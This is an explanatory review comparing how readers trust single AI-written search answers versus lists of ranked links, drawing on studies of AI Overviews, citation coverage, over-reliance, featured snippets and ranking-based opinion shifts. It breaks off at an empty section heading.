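# Trust in a single AI-written answer compared with a list of search results

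## How a list of links and a written answer reach the reader

Since the 1990s, search engines have mostly returned ranked results, which are lists of links with short extracts. The engine orders the links and the user chooses among them. Many people now receive a synthesised answer as well, or instead. An AI system writes this single piece of text from several web pages or from its training, with or without links. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity give such answers in their own apps. For some searches, Google shows one, called an AI Overview, above its ranked results. It also offers AI Mode, in which the written answer is the main reply.

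Lists of search results and AI-written answers both draw on the same web, and sometimes on the same index of it. A reader given a list compares the pages and decides which to believe, whereas software has already chosen among the pages by the time a reader sees a written answer.

In an invented example, Aldermere Air has cancelled a traveller's flight, and the traveller wants the phone number for refunds.

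### From the question to the list

Most of the work behind a list of search results happens before anyone searches. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving in its guide for website owners. There is no central register of web pages, so programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Weeks before the cancellation, a crawler might have fetched Aldermere's contact page, a travel forum where customers swap advice about refunds, and a commercial directory of helpline numbers for hundreds of companies.

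In the next step, indexing, the engine analyses each page's text, title and images, groups near-identical pages, and picks one from each group to represent the rest. It also records details such as the page's language and the country it serves. Google does not promise to index every page it processes, and says low quality is one common reason for leaving a page out.

When the traveller types "Aldermere Air refund number", the engine finds matching pages and ranks them. Google says hundreds of factors can affect relevance, including the user's location, language and device. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard components of a search engine: an index that records which words occur on which pages and how often, and link analysis, which judges a page partly by the other pages that link to it. Google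 does not accept payment for a higher place in this ranking, but it sells advertisements on the same page under a label such as "Sponsored".

The traveller might see, from the top, a labelled advertisement from a firm that pursues refunds for a fee, the airline's contact page, the directory with a different number in its extract, and a forum thread with the question of whether the directory's number is genuine as its title. The traveller can see that the two numbers differ and that one appears next to the airline's own domain name, although the list doesn't establish which number is right.

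### From the question to the answer

Answer systems with web access mostly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. A language model is software that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it.

First, the system splits the question into several searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. For the traveller, it might search at once for Aldermere's refund policy, customer service hours and telephone number. Second, Google runs these searches through its ordinary ranking systems and index, so a page that isn't in the index can't be used in the answer either. Third, the system picks out the passages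 relevant to the question. Fourth, the model writes a reply and attaches links, or citations, as its sources.

Errors can arise when an answer combines information from different sources. Suppose Aldermere's contact page gives the helpline's opening hours in plain text but shows the number only inside an image, while the directory prints a number in a sentence. The reply might then tell the traveller to ring the directory's number between eight and eight and to expect the money within seven working days. The hours and the seven days come from the airline, so if the only link at the end leads to the airline's site, it supports two of the three facts, and the traveller can't tell which two without opening it. Scammers also target this step when they plant false phone numbers on the web.

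In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke a large collection of Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. Another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers' software retrieved, though the software may have missed relevant text in some of those cases.

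Xu and colleagues also found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ranked results for the same search. They infer that Google selects sources for Overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking. Fan-out may explain at least part of the gap, because the extra searches bring back pages that the original search would not have put on its first page, even under the same ranking rules. Either way, readers who scroll down to the list will not always find the page behind the answer.

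Zhang and colleagues put queries gathered in the summer of 2025 to six AI search systems and found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Newer models have since replaced the versions they tested, and a system that cites nothing may still have retrieved pages without displaying them. But when a model does answer from training alone, it has to reconstruct Aldermere's number from text that may be years old.

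### How often people now get an answer

According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an Overview appears only when the company's systems determine that it adds something to the ordinary results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) cites July 2026 estimates that about 43% (Similarweb) or 48% (Semrush) of searches have an Overview. A year earlier, the estimates ranged from about 13% to 20%.

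Academic counts from 2026 vary far more, and much of the spread seems to come from the choice of queries. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches in March and April. The figure was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, which implies that only about one in thirteen searches was a question. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports 51.5% for a set of real users' queries, and *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports 97.0% for 499 English queries. A traveller who types "How do I get a refund from Aldermere Air?" is much more likely to see an Overview than one who types "Aldermere Air refund".

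Products built wholly around written answers have also become very large. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and announced that Google had combined it with AI Overviews in one search experience. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app had also passed a billion monthly users by late October. Both are company figures that count anyone who used the product at least once in a month, so they don't measure how many questions each person asked.

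### Which cues reach the reader

Readers judging an unfamiliar claim look for signs of where it came from and whether anyone disputes it. A list of links and a written answer provide different signs.

| Cue | Ranked results | Synthesised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Beside every result | On the citations, if there are any and the screen shows them |
| Rival results | On the same page, one under another | Below an AI Overview; often absent in a chat app |
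| Disagreement between pages | Often visible in the extracts | Visible only if the model writes it into the text |
| Advertising label | On each paid link | Still on Google's paid links around an Overview |
| The source's own wording | In the extract | Mostly replaced by the model's wording |

Google's AI Overview still shows the domain names of its sources, but less prominently than a list of links does. On a desktop computer, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an Overview highlights up to three sources on its right-hand side, with a button that shows the rest. On a phone, it may show none until the user taps "Show more". A phone user may therefore see the answer before seeing the name of any site.

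Advertising labels are better preserved on pages with an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues observed that Google's sponsored links continued to appear on these pages, sometimes above the Overview. A sponsored link to the firm that pursues refunds for a fee would still be labelled as an ad.

Disagreement between sources is what a written answer is most likely to lose. In the list, the airline's number and the directory's number appear a few lines apart, so any reader can notice that they differ. An answer could include a warning that sources conflict, but if it gives one number without comment, the traveller has no reason to be suspicious. Readers who scroll past an Overview can still find the conflict in the list below it, but a chat app often provides no such list.

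### What five search systems did with the same 11,000 questions

The example assumes that a system will use the number from one page and leave out the doubts raised on another. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined how real systems choose. They gave five systems 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, 1,000 on each of eleven topics. The systems were OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini without web access, the same model with web search, Perplexity's search paired with the model Grok, Google's AI Overviews, and Google's ranked results.

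The systems that cite sources drew on rather different parts of the web. Among each system's hundred most-cited domains, Overviews overlapped with ranked results by 68%, while GPT with search overlapped with them by only 25%. Forums and social media made up 13.4% of the domains in ranked results, 8.5% of those in Overviews, and almost none of those that GPT or Perplexity cited. A forum thread that questions the directory's number would therefore have a fair chance of appearing in the traveller's list but would be very unlikely to be among GPT's sources.

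Being cited is one thing and shaping the answer is another, so Huang and colleagues also measured how much of each answer its various sources supported. They split answers to 1,100 of the questions per system into single factual statements and cut the cited pages into blocks of about a hundred words. A second model then estimated how probable it was that a given block supported a given statement. Each page received the score of its best block for each statement, averaged over the statements. From these page scores they computed a measure called Equal Coverage:

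EC = (1/K) × Σ |pₖ − p̄|

K is the number of cited pages, pₖ is the score of page k, and p̄ is the average score of the cited pages. An answer that draws evenly on its sources has an EC of zero. If the traveller's answer cited three pages that scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would be 0.5 and the EC about 0.27.

Overviews averaged 0.177 and GPT with search 0.164, a small difference in GPT's favour that was no longer statistically significant on the 338 questions where both systems produced an answer that could be scored. In Overviews, forum and social media pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average of the pages cited beside them, and pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below. Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above. An Overview can thus list a forum among its sources but take little from it. A thread where angry customers warn each other about a helpline falls into both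 low-scoring groups.

These gaps do not prove unfair treatment. A forum page may score low because it is wrong or because it repeats what a better page already covered, and Huang and colleagues say they did not judge which sources deserved more weight. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring. Short pages appeared to do very badly, but that penalty nearly disappeared in a rechecked sample when the researchers averaged over all of a page's blocks instead of using only the best one. Forum posts are often short, so the same artefact may inflate the forum gap.

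The paper's best-known figure is a fall of up to 60% in tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". They made up 2.5% of the text that GPT wrote without web access, 1.5% of what it wrote with search, and 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues conclude that search removes hedging but preserves confident language, but their numbers support a weaker claim. Words of certainty, such as "always", also fell, from 1.0% to 0.5% in Overviews, although their ratio to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49. In Perplexity's answers, tentative words fell only to 2.2%. The baseline is also another AI system's prose, so the comparison does not establish that the answers dropped caution present in the cited pages, which is what would matter most to a traveller whose forum source had written "this may be the old number".

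The questions date from around 2018 and GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the exact percentages will have changed. Huang and colleagues also didn't show any of these answers to readers. Finding out whether people notice the missing forum, or mistake a plain sentence for a certain one, would require a different kind of study.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Such studies measure both trust and reliance, which everyday speech does not distinguish. Trust is a belief that an answer or a system is reliable, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. For example, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, then combined the five ratings into one score. Reliance is acting on an answer, as the traveller does by dialling the number,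 and researchers measure it by what people choose or do.

People can act on an answer without trusting it. Someone may doubt the phone number but ring it anyway because the queue at the airline's desk is an hour long. Li and Aral also asked people whether they would share a response with a friend. This measure falls between trust and action because it concerns an action but relies on what people say they would do.

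Each can be excessive. Over-trust is trust greater than the reliability of the thing trusted. Over-reliance is accepting an answer that is wrong, and its opposite, under-reliance, is rejecting an answer that is right. As rates:

over-reliance rate = P(accepts | answer wrong)

under-reliance rate = P(rejects | answer right)

The upright bar means "given that". The first rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepted. The second covers only right answers. An experiment in which every answer was right could not measure over-reliance, however trusting its participants were.

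If 90 out of 100 answers are right and a user accepts all 100, the user is right 90 times. But the user has also accepted all 10 wrong answers, so the over-reliance rate is 100%. The under-reliance rate is zero, because the user rejected no right answers. A user who correctly believes that the system is right 90% of the time does not over-trust it, but can still act on every mistake it makes.

A second user checks some of the answers, accepting 81 of the 90 right ones and rejecting 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The over-reliance rate falls to 20% and the under-reliance rate rises to 10%. Yet this user makes 81 + 8 = 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the user who checked nothing, so by that count alone, checking did not help.

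The count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The second user rejected 9 right answers and avoided 8 wrong ones, so checking is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 9/8 as much harm as rejecting a right one, ignoring the time spent checking. In a pub quiz, it may not do that much harm. A traveller who rejects the right number spends a few minutes on the airline's website, but one who accepts a wrong number may read out card details to a stranger.

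## Three views on whether a single answer invites too much trust

People who study and build search systems disagree about whether written answers make readers too trusting, and they disagreed before ChatGPT existed. Most of their arguments fit one of three views. According to the comparison view, people judge sources by comparing them, and a single fluent answer removes that comparison, so they believe too much. According to the effort view, answers save work with little loss of accuracy, because people already discount what they know an AI wrote and a good system filters sources better than a hurried reader. According to the shared-web view, lists and answers draw on the same unreliable material online, so the danger depends more on what a system retrieves and filters out than on how it displays the result.

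### The comparison view

Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2021), in *The dilemma of the direct answer*, describe how search engines went from gathering sources to recommending a single one, and then to extracting an answer from it, like an oracle. They grant that users seem to prefer direct answers but argue that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear. Potthast had already described this tradeoff in a talk summarized in *Conversational Search* (2020), a research seminar report. People gain speed and convenience but accept a risk of errors and a "reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that they consider fewer possible answers. A voice assistant is the extreme case because it reads out one result and usually gives no hint that others exist.

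Shah and Bender (2022) give the fullest version of the argument in *Situating Search*. They start from the premise that people search to learn what information is available as well as to fetch facts. They borrow a scheme that sorts searches by four either-or choices, which gives 16 search strategies. A person may be looking for a known item or just scanning, and may want to select something or to learn. They may be able to specify the target or only to recognise it, and may need the information itself or a description of the sources that hold it. A direct answer suits people who can already say exactly what they want, but Shah and Bender think it serves most of the others badly.

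They imagine someone who asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list shows that range, so the person can begin to work out who offers what. An answer that blends several of these pages, with a link or two at the end, gives the person much less information for working that out.

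Shah and Bender also give the example of someone in the US who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right line depends on their hospital or insurance plan. Many web pages say that "you" can call at any hour, and only the surrounding site makes clear who "you" are. A list shows which organisation each result belongs to. Shah and Bender say this gives the person a chance, though no guarantee, of noticing that the organisation matters. A written answer would probably give one number and omit the condition. In the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender describes a real case in which a long wait on hold ended with a nurse who couldn't help because a friend's medical plan didn't qualify.

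Parts of this argument are out of date. Shah and Bender were writing about models with no reliable link between text and source, which they expected to produce strings of digits that merely looked like phone numbers. Retrieval makes that less likely. They also held that language models do no reasoning, which is hard to maintain now that models solve difficult mathematical problems. But the nurse problem remains, because a real number copied correctly from a real page is still useless to someone on the wrong plan. Bender still held to the broader position when OpenAI and Meta later introduced search bots, writing that neither language models nor chatbots were "good technology for information access".

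The next premise is that the tone of an answer implies the matter is closed, while a list only offers places to look. Shah and Bender also cite earlier research for the claim that people are more likely to trust software that sounds conversational. In 2021, Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Answering such a question directly means accepting its assumption that some language is the ugliest.

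Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, doubt that links to sources repair much of this. They interviewed people with doctoral-level training as they used Perplexity, Bing Copilot and YouChat, and one participant admitted to assuming a citation was valid without checking it. If that is common, an unopened citation makes a statement more believable, and does so equally whether or not the cited page supports it. Another participant expected regular use to end the habit of checking sources altogether. Venkit and colleagues also worry that people who stop comparing sources will lose the skill, but each participant had only one 90-minute session, which can't show whether a habit fades over months.

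Even if all these premises are true, they show only that readers lose evidence. Whether readers trust the answer too much also depends on how reliable it is. Someone who used to weigh four poor pages and now accepts one good summary may have good reason to be more confident than before.

The premise most open to doubt is that people given a list of results compare them. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (2023) explains that standard methods for evaluating search engines assume a reader works down the results in order and stops when satisfied. Such a reader may open one page, believe it and leave, in which case they would not have compared sources even without the written answer.

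Shah and Bender reply that a reader with a list of results can at least ask where they came from and what is missing, while a single answer gives little basis for such questions. They call systems that place misinformation beside credible sources "clearly insufficient", though, and want software that helps people tell sources apart. Venkit and colleagues saw participants look over more sources in a list than in an answer. But these participants were specialists thinking aloud for an interviewer, so they probably compared sources more carefully than a stranded traveller would.

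Shah and Bender also concede that direct answers suit simple look-ups, except on sensitive matters such as how much alcohol is safe with a strong opioid painkiller. This concession weakens their case considerably when it comes to fraud, because finding a phone number for refunds is a very simple look-up, yet a false number can cost the caller their savings.

### The effort view

*Situating Search* was partly a reply to *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's research division. *Rethinking Search* treats ranking as a symptom of a problem with search engines, which give people a selection of possible answers that is a burden to work through. It argues that people with a question would rather ask an expert.

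Metzler and colleagues use the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns documents, while a language model of the time returned a coherent paragraph with no sign of how authoritative it was. The system they wanted would compare sources for the reader, set out the evidence for both benefits and risks, and cite it, much as a good Wikipedia article does. It would favour authoritative pages, cover differing perspectives fairly and use words the reader understands.

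Metzler and colleagues presented this as a research proposal. They wanted to replace the search index with a single model, whereas Google's written answers still rely on the index. They also said developers would have to deal with fabricated statements before people could trust the output as they trust a human expert, a condition that later enthusiasts tend to leave out.

Broder and McAfee (2023) take an economic view in *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search*. They too worked at Google Research, though they wrote in their own names. Searching is free, but it takes time, typing, scrolling and the mental work of wording a query and choosing among results. Misleading content reduces the benefit. They call these non-monetary costs and benefits "Delphic", after the oracle, the same image that Potthast, Hagen and Stein use for the danger. Chatbots reduce many of these costs, and Broder and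 McAfee add that safety risks are "arguably lower" because the reader doesn't need to leave the search engine. That is a fair point about malicious pages, but a false phone number in the answer can harm a reader who never clicks a link.

They also note that the time gains vanish if people have to check every answer. The point is easy to put in numbers. If an answer saves s minutes compared with a list, a check takes c minutes, and the reader checks a fraction f of answers, then:

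average time saved = s − f × c

If an answer saves four minutes and checking it takes five, a reader who checks one answer in five saves three minutes per answer on average, while a reader who checks four in five saves nothing. The effort view therefore depends on readers checking only some answers and choosing the right ones to check.

Researchers disagree about when the effort of searching matters most. Shah and Bender would limit direct answers largely to look-ups, but *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* presents AI as especially useful for complex searches. In those searches, a reader often has the most to learn from seeing the range of sources.

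The effort view also makes two assumptions, one about readers and one about systems. The first is that readers already know AI text can be wrong and allow for it. Participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), who used both web search and a chat system, said they knowingly weighed ease against the risk of misinformation and missing sources. Some of Venkit and colleagues' participants found answer engines more work than a list because they didn't trust the answers without checking them.

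The premise about systems is that they choose sources better than a person in a hurry. A search company can compare far more pages than any reader and has years of experience with spam. In *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, Google tells website owners that it checks the accuracy of responses and links, and it advises owners whose content it has misattributed. Some outside support comes from Xu and colleagues, who found the domains cited in AI Overviews more credible than those on the first page of results. However, a credible domain can still host a false claim, and a model can misreport a good page.

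Companies may also have a growing legal reason to filter. In June, Bonk (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court had held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, errors in written answers will cost the company money as well as harm its reputation.

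The premise about readers is the weaker of the two. A general suspicion of AI doesn't help readers identify which answers are wrong. A traveller might be 95% sure of a phone number on the airline's own site and only 85% sure of the same number in an AI answer, but would probably still call it.

Metzler and colleagues propose showing where each piece of information came from, so that readers can judge its authority. A defender of the effort view could add that people know which questions are risky even when they can't tell which answers are wrong, so they can save their checking for questions about medicines and bank details. Broder and McAfee are less confident. They warn that polished output may create "a false perception of reliability", citing a highly experienced lawyer who accepted a chatbot's citations to court cases that didn't exist. The lawyer didn't check them, even though the stakes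 were obvious and checking sources was part of the job.

### The shared-web view

People on both sides of that argument make points that support the shared-web view. Shah and Bender complain that people who spread misinformation already push their pages up the ranked results. Broder and McAfee observe that carefully curating the pages an engine holds, including safety checks, reduces bad content "regardless of ranking". The same reasoning applies to both the list and the single answer. If Google dropped the commercial directory from its index, the directory's false Aldermere number would disappear from the list and from any answer built on that index. If Google kept the directory and ranked it highly, the traveller could see the number in either format.

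Another premise is that manipulators follow the audience. They pushed pages up the rankings when people read rankings, and now they write pages for AI systems to repeat. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Mueller, who works at Google, advised against one such low-effort tactic, using listicles (articles in list form, such as "the ten best airlines for refunds") to appear in AI search. Mueller's reason was that the systems will eventually catch up. This fits the shared-web view, which would treat spam in AI answers as a continuation of the old contest over rankings. But "eventually" implies that some of this spam works for now, and a scammer may need a false number to stay up for only a few days.

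If these premises hold, debating format is mostly a distraction. Better filtering would protect readers of both lists and single answers, while even a well-designed warning would do little for someone whose available sources all repeat the same lie.

AI-written answers and lists of search results share a pool of pages but often take different ones from it, as Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, so the premise that both draw on the same web is doubtful. A written answer can also be wrong when every page behind it is right, because the model can add its own errors, which cleaning up the web would not prevent.

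Defenders of the shared-web view can reply that choosing different pages is a matter of retrieval, which is where they already place the danger. This reply preserves the view but narrows it. Because of query fan-out, the decision to write an answer changes what the system retrieves, so format and retrieval are not fully separate causes. Defenders can only say that errors introduced by the model are a different problem from planted falsehoods. That is a reasonable answer for fraud, since a scammer profits from a false number only if it belongs to the scammer.

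### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to the size of two quantities. For a false detail such as a scammer's phone number:

P(harm) = P(shown) × P(acts | shown)

The first factor is the chance that a search shows the reader the false detail. The second is the chance that the reader then acts on it, which for written answers is close to the over-reliance rate. According to the comparison view, written answers raise the second factor. According to the effort view, they lower the first and have little effect on the second. According to the shared-web view, the first factor matters more, and it varies more with filtering quality than with format.

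The number of people who call a scammer depends on both how often a false number appears and how often people who see it call it, as some invented figures show. Suppose a list of search results shows a false refund number in 100 of 1,000 searches, usually near the right one, and 20% of the people who see it call it. That makes 20 calls to the scammer. Suppose written answers show the false number in only 40 of 1,000 searches, but 60% of the people who see it call it. That makes 24 calls, even though the false number appeared less than half as often. If only 40% had called, there would have been 16 calls, and the written answers would have been safer.

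Readers have little reason to keep checking a system that is rarely wrong, so better filtering could slowly raise the share who act on the errors that remain.

Four factual questions follow, and different findings would favour different views.

| Question | For the comparison view | For the effort view | For the shared-web view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people say they trust an answer more than links? | More trust in answers that are no more reliable | Less trust in text that they know an AI wrote | Trust that depends on the sources, whatever the format |
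| What do people decide when the information is wrong? | More acceptance of a false claim in an answer than in a list | About equal acceptance, with less effort | About equal acceptance when the same pages lie behind both |
| Do people check? | Comparison of sources in lists, but few opened citations | Little comparison in lists, and checks on answers when stakes are high | Checks that fail because other pages repeat the falsehood |
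| Do answers lead to more dangerous sites? | Little either way, since the view concerns belief | Fewer dangerous sites than in lists | Larger gaps between well-filtered and badly filtered systems than between formats |

Stated trust is the easiest to study but matters least, because how much people rely on an answer doesn't always match how much they say they trust it. Their decisions about wrong information are better evidence, provided that both groups see the same falsehood. If one group reads a false answer and the other reads a list of accurate pages, the experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of content, and the comparison view can seem right only because one group had worse information. A fair test would put the false claim in both formats and include the true one in the list only if a real search would have shown it there.

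Equal acceptance in such a test would count against the comparison view but wouldn't distinguish between the other two. To do that, researchers would need to compare the effect of changing the filtering while keeping the format fixed with the effect of changing the format while keeping the pages fixed.

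## How far people trusted search rankings and automated advice before chatbots

The comparison view assumes that people given a list of search results compare them. Researchers measured how people used rankings and responded to other automated advice long before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

### Reordered search results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked the eye movements of college students who answered ten questions using Google. Some students saw the results in Google's order, some saw the first two swapped, and some saw the whole page reversed, with the tenth result on top. The students strongly favoured links in high positions, even when the extracts there were less relevant. Those who got worse rankings examined the page more closely but still did less well.

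*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper from the same team, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment had only 22 students, 16 of them with usable eye-tracking data, and none suspected that anyone had altered the results. The average click fell on position 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. Students with reversed pages did click lower, but their average would have been about 8.3 if they had chosen the same results as the others.

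Joachims and colleagues also recorded what 29 other students looked at on unaltered results pages. Before clicking the top result, the students had looked at the second result 57% of the time, the third 30% and the fifth 9%. When people compared sources in a list, they usually glanced at one or two nearby results.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, gave 30 science students 16 computing questions and a copy of Google that showed some result lists in reverse order. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks when listed first and 10% when listed last. Its tenth result got 41% when listed first and 2% when listed last. Other students, who ranked the same results from a randomly ordered list, largely agreed with Google about which were best, so the better pages were recognisable.

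Pan's team read this pattern as trust in Google. Keane and colleagues suggest that people may instead be "satisficing", or stopping at the first result that seems good enough. They point out that the bias also appears when the results are a plain text list. A satisficing reader may not particularly trust Google and may simply not want to read ten extracts.

The habit of trusting highly ranked results may also have weakened. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the 2007 experiment with 25 German students in 2016. A result's position still affected where the students looked, but relevance mattered more for what they clicked. When Google's best result was at the bottom of the page, it still drew about half of first clicks. Most of the students were taking courses related to library and information science, so they may have been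 better searchers than average.

The reversed lists did at least arouse some suspicion. Schultheiß and colleagues found that students spent 37.6 seconds on a reversed page and 16.5 on a normal one. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank on web search*, likewise found that people took longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the first screen of results. Poor results at the top of a list prompt readers to search longer, even if they often fail, but nothing in a fluent paragraph warns them that a phone number is wrong.

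These experiments mostly measure clicks, and a person who clicks a link has only decided to look at a page. A traveller who opens the commercial directory can still notice its advertisements and go back.

### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson asked in 2015 whether the order of results could change opinions as well as clicks. Their paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to a US Senate committee, describes five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. They call the influence of biased rankings the "search engine manipulation effect".

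In each of the first three experiments, 102 voters from around San Diego answered questions about Australia's 2010 election, which was chosen because hardly any of them knew the candidates. Participants read short biographies, said how they would vote, and then searched for up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 pages. One group saw pages favouring Julia Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Tony Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced order. All participants then said again how they would vote.

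Epstein and Robertson report the change as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the total number of people in the two biased groups who, before searching, supported the candidate favoured by their group's results, and x′ is the total afterwards. The VMP was 48.4% in the first experiment and 63.3% in the second. In the second, a result favouring the other candidate was placed fourth to disguise the bias, and 85% of people in the biased groups showed no awareness of it.

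These percentages are easy to misread. Zweig's *Watching the watchers* works through the first experiment, in which the favoured candidate's support rose from 8 to 22 in one group of 34 people and from 23 to 24 in the other. Total support rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48%, but the 15 extra votes came from 68 people, so the net shift was about 22% of participants. The VMP is a sound measure of relative growth, but Zweig objects that Epstein and Robertson go on to treat it as the share of undecided voters whom a biased ranking can sway, which roughly doubles the effect in a two-way race.

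The effect shrank when people knew the candidates. In a study of 2,150 people in India during the 2014 general election, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 10.6%. Zweig calculated that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of the voters in each group. The often-quoted figure of 20% leaves out people who turned against the candidate that the ranking promoted. The figure of 80% comes from one of many demographic subgroups, and with enough small subgroups, one will show an extreme result by chance.

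*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), from Epstein's group, reports that the group and other researchers have replicated the original result in part or in full several times, and that it extends to topics outside politics. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication by the same group, notes that in the national US experiment, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted even further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. The group suspects that the cause is excessive faith in computer output, but people who noticed the bias may also have read more of the slanted pages.

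The San Diego result is a problem for the comparison view. Participants had 15 minutes and links to all 30 pages, yet the order of the links alone still changed many votes. But they knew almost nothing about the subject, like a traveller who needs an unfamiliar phone number.

### A featured snippet above the list

In 2014, Google began showing a short answer taken from a web page in a box above the results for some searches. These boxes, called featured snippets, are the closest predecessor of AI Overviews, although an Overview combines several pages instead of quoting one.

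*Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) reports a test of featured snippets on 96 people in the United Kingdom. Each person answered four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, before and after seeing a page of results. One page had ten ordinary results, half of them accurate. The other three each had nine ordinary results below a snippet, which was right on one page, wrong on another, and opposed to the person's first answer on the third.

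| Page shown | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary results | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Right snippet and nine results | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Wrong snippet and nine results | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet opposed to first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

About 68% of people gave the wrong answer after seeing a wrong snippet, compared with 34% after seeing the mixed list. People's confidence rose whether the snippet was right or wrong. They also rated wrong snippets as more credible than right ones, with averages of 8.53 and 6.83 on an 11-point scale.

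The paper's significance tests seem to count each answer ten times, once for every result on the page. The test statistic for the wrong snippet is 225.73, but 96 pairs of answers can't produce a value above 96. If each answer counts once, the fall after a wrong snippet is still highly significant and the rise after a right one is modestly significant. The changes on the other two pages are no longer significant.

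Bink and colleagues contrast their result, in which a single snippet box swayed people, with earlier work in which ordinary results did so when eight out of ten pointed the same way. But the box differed from the ordinary results in its text as well as its position. Software picked text for the box that answered the question directly, while the ordinary results had general summaries of their pages. Participants also couldn't open any of the pages, so the experiment shows what people believe without checking, but not how often they would check.

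The correct snippet helped, as the effort view would predict, raising the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, while the wrong one lowered it by 30. On these figures, if all mistakes were equally serious, snippets would leave people better informed on average when more than about two-thirds of them were correct.

In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found that people tended to adopt a featured snippet's position on debated topics such as school uniforms, and to use its reasoning in their own arguments.

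### Single answers and the "answer bot effect"

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, applied the voting method to single answers in three experiments with 1,736 people. The first two again used Gillard and Abbott, with or without an answer box above the search results. The box openly argued for one candidate, and one version began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". The third used Australia's 2019 election and an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which read out one, four or six answers and displayed no list.

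The last column below converts each VMP into votes gained per 100 people, assuming that they began evenly split.

| What people saw or heard | People in biased groups | VMP | Votes gained per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased list | 208 | 44.1% | 22 |
| Biased list with matching box | 213 | 48.7% | 24 |
| Balanced list with biased box | 119 | 38.6% | 19 |
| One biased spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 22 |
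| Four biased spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% | 30 |
| Six biased spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% | 33 |

Adding a box to a list that was already biased did not significantly change votes, though people opened fewer results, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25. When the list supported both candidates equally, the box did change votes.

One spoken answer shifted about as many votes as a biased list of 30 search results. The answer was two sentences long, whereas people with the list searched for about four minutes and opened about four pages. This fits the comparison view, since the single answer had about the same effect with far less material. But the two figures come from separate experiments with different candidates and content, so comparing them isn't a fair test of format.

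In the balanced-list experiment, the box changed votes but had no significant effect on how much people liked or trusted the candidates. Epstein and colleagues note that the box contained almost no information about them. Participants who had to choose between two strangers may have followed the box to break a tie, or because they took it as a hint about what the researchers wanted, rather than because they believed it.

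Awareness of bias gave some protection here, unlike with rankings. Among people who saw a biased box above a balanced list, the VMP was 12.5% for those who reported bias and 44.4% for the rest. After four spoken answers, the figures were 21.7% and 75.0%, but after six, the two groups barely differed. Only 4.9% of people who heard a single biased answer, with nothing to compare it to, reported any bias.

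### Automation bias

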